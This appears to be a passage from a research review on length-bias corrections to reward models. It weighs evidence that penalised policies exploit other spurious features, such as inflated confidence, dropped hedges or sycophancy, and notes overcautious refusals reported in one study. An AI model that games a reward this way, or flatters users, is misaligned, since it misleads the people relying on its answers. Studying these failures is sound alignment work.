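According to a second theorem, measuring true quality and every other spurious feature in both policies' responses is enough to identify the outcome. This nearly restates the definitions. It is hard to apply in practice because someone has to measure true quality and list the spurious features in advance.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the reward with and without the correction, using best-of-$n$ selection or a short training run. Developers should use at least two starting policies from different model families, because the choice of policy can affect the outcome. They should track length, confidence and sycophancy at a minimum, and report the spread of the rewards before and after the correction. The judge of quality should not share the reward model's criteria, or it may reproduce the model's errors.

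Random variation can make a harmless correction look like substitution. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in any tracked feature as substitution if it exceeds the margin of error, with no adjustment for the number of features. With ten independent features and a 5 percent error rate for each, a harmless correction would have about a 40 percent chance of being counted as substitution. Tracking fewer features reduces false alarms but makes a real substitution easier to miss, because the test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

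### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, with GRPO to see whether substitution happens in practice. The reward was the score from Skywork Llama 8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps, with four random seeds per penalty.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA that require a written answer. For each trivia question, the policy also output a probability that its answer was correct. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared the answers with the official ones.

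| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answer has higher confidence than wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
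| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

(Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence. The row below it compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one, so 50 percent would mean that confidence carries no information. The last row is a test of sycophancy.)

Training without a penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline. With the stronger penalty, the changes in length, trivia accuracy, confidence and calibration are statistically significant. Sycophancy didn't change significantly, but the starting model already abandoned so many correct answers that there was little room for an increase. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, in which confidence replaces length.

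The accuracy figure for the stronger penalty is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of 29 to 52 percent. Sampling 1,000 questions would add only about 3 points of uncertainty either way, so the four runs must have differed a good deal, and one or two of them may account for much of the drop.

### Was it substitution?

The stronger penalty worsened calibration mainly by lowering accuracy. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the stronger one. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence accounted for the other 4.

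One such explanation is that short answers leave out hedges. Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model and four others on answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the correct answer carried the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. A length penalty would lower the reward for hedged answers further, because the hedge adds tokens. The policy could learn to drop hedges just to avoid this lower reward, and the habit might carry over to the probabilities it states.

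Dropping hedges can't directly explain the lower accuracy, though, because a correct trivia answer is still correct without its hedge. A general loss of ability doesn't easily explain it either, since MMLU scores held. But MMLU answers are single letters, so a policy could get worse at writing out answers without its score falling. Lamparth and colleagues think it unlikely that the penalized policies declined to answer more often, but they didn't measure this.

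The strength of the penalty is a bigger problem for their interpretation. Among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, this reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.134 with length. If lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would cancel that correlation only if rewards for the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 30 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of just two points means an 88 percent preference, so the real spread is probably far smaller. In that case, the stronger penalty, and probably the weaker one too, would have turned a slight preference for long responses into a strong preference for short ones.

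The lengths are consistent with this. Unpenalized training added only 12 tokens to the average response, although a 256-token limit during training may have restricted growth. The weaker penalty returned responses to about their original length, with no clear loss of accuracy. Accuracy clearly fell only when the stronger penalty made responses 11 percent shorter than they were originally. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an excessive length penalty can reduce accuracy while MMLU scores hold steady, but much weaker evidence about a penalty of the right size.

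Whether to call the result substitution or overcorrection also depends on whether confidence is spurious. Before training, correct answers had higher stated confidence than wrong ones 71 percent of the time, so confidence carried information about accuracy, at least across questions. If the same holds among answers to a single question, confidence would be a relevant feature by the paper's definition, and the result would be overcorrection. The policy gets worse either way, but a developer would fix overcorrection by reducing the penalty, whereas substitution might require correcting for confidence.

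Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the reward depends more on confidence in the penalized policy's responses. They suggest comparing rewards with stated confidence among responses to the same prompt, holding length constant. Another control would be to shorten the policy's responses without a reward model, for instance by fine-tuning the policy on its own shortest answers. If trivia accuracy fell just as far, the shortening itself would be the cause.

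Lamparth and colleagues cite some evidence from other models, a 2025 experiment in which Yuchun Miao and others applied a length penalty to PPO with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The win rate still fell late in training, and the policies produced overcautious refusals. This is consistent with the policies exploiting a different feature in place of length, but the researchers showed the refusals through examples and didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

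### Two corrections tested by selection

Lamparth and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' calibration method and the removal of a length direction from the activations, two corrections designed to match the size of the bias. For each AlpacaEval prompt, they compared the response the corrected reward model ranked highest with the one the original ranked highest. A length-controlled win rate above 50 percent means the correction led to better choices, according to the automated judge.

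| Reward model | Length correlation, original | Length correlation, direction removed | Win rate | Length correlation, calibrated | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 54.4% | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | 46.2% | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | 51.5% | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | 51.7% | −0.138 | 48.2% |
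| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | 51.8% | −0.228 | 51.2% |

(Correlations are among responses to the same prompt.)

Removing the direction improved the choices of four of the five reward models. Calibration clearly helped two models and clearly hurt two others. It also lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy in choosing solutions to grade-school math problems from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

The remaining correlation with length is a poor guide to which corrections worked. Removing the direction brought the AllenAI model's correlation almost to zero, as intended, but produced the worst win rate in the table. Calibration left the smallest Skywork model with a strong preference for short responses, yet its choices still improved slightly. This supports Lamparth and colleagues' main argument that developers can't judge a correction by its effect on the feature it targets. The results don't show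 substitution, because they measured no other features in the chosen responses. The AllenAI model may have done worse simply because its slight preference for shorter responses was useful.

### Length and sycophancy

Other features can substitute for length only if they are correlated with it. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a correlation in 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were on average 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

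A length penalty might therefore favor sycophantic responses, since explaining to someone why they were wrong takes more words. This is a plausible way for one proxy to replace another, but the study measured existing responses and did not train a model. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment, which did apply a penalty. The two results may also concern different behaviors, since siding with someone in a personal dispute differs from abandoning a correct answer under pressure.

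### What thirty published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and concluded that none reports enough evidence to certify success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the selection tests above. Another twelve report better quality in the policy's own responses but don't report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen don't measure the change in the policy's quality. None of the 30 measures confidence in the policy's responses.

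This finding is about missing evidence, so any of the twelve could be a full success, a contaminated success or, if the judge shared the reward model's errors, a harmful substitution. The same researchers devised the standard, and most of the surveyed works predate it.

### The best case for corrections

Several corrections have made responses shorter without an apparent loss of quality, including bias fitting and balancing the Stack data by length.

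BIASREDUCER, which edits a reward model's final weights, can be compared with the GRPO experiment because one of the policies Liu and colleagues trained was also Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. After the edit, this policy's responses became shorter with almost no change in judged quality, and the same automated judge rated them less sycophantic and less unnecessarily verbose. A correction can therefore shorten this policy's responses without making them more flattering. The results may differ because the strength of the edit came from a rule that limited the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, whereas the GRPO penalty was fixed.

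However, a judge of general quality could miss the kind of damage found with TriviaQA, because a confident wrong answer can read as well as a correct one, and the judge may not know the fact in question. Answers checked for correctness are better evidence. When Lamparth and colleagues removed the length direction from the four newer reward models in their selection tests, the models' accuracy in choosing math solutions hardly changed. The removal therefore did little harm on those problems, but there was also little bias to remove.

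The strongest result by checked accuracy comes from reasoning models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that removing GRPO's division by response length made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. This changed the training algorithm rather than the scorer, and it may have worked so well because the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. When the rest of the reward is close to the true standard, a policy that can no longer gain from length has few ways to gain other than by being right. A learned reward for open-ended responses may leave other ways to raise the score without improving the response.

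### Whether credit moves in essay scorers

An essay engine can replace length with another proxy before any writer reacts. When developers drop length from a regression and fit the remaining features again, the weight of each remaining feature $j$ changes to

$$b_j' = b_j + b_{\text{length}}\,d_j$$

where $d_j$ is that feature's weight in a regression that predicts length from the remaining features. Suppose an engine has two standardized features, length with a weight of 0.5 and organization with a weight of 0.2, and they correlate at 0.7. Without length, the weight on organization rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.55. The engine no longer counts words, but its scores still correlate with word count at 0.7.

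There is fairly strong evidence that length still influenced e-rater's scores after ETS removed the explicit length feature. The two features with the highest weights together still approximated word count.

In e-rater, the credit moved within the scoring formula, which differs from reward bias substitution. Subtracting a length term from a finished reward doesn't change the weights on other features, so any substitution comes from how the policy responds to the new reward. Methods that retrain the reward model, such as ODIN, could produce both effects.

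The evidence that the problem moved from length to rare vocabulary is weaker. E-rater came to depend less on length and more on vocabulary, and BABEL's essays, which were full of rare words, later scored well. But there were no BABEL essays without rare words for comparison, and when ETS researchers swapped rarer words into real essays, most scores stayed the same. E-rater may have given rare words some weight, but these results don't show that this weight was shifted from length or that students began using more rare words.

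Showing substitution by writers would require evidence of how their essays changed after a correction. Attali's results for an equal-weights version of e-rater came from essays already written, so they are an audit in the sense used here. Pearson's template detector provides closer evidence, because test takers responded to it. Many switched to new templates that the detector didn't yet recognize, which is the same exploit in another form. Better advice online may have improved some answers, but Pearson didn't report whether independent readers thought the writing had improved.
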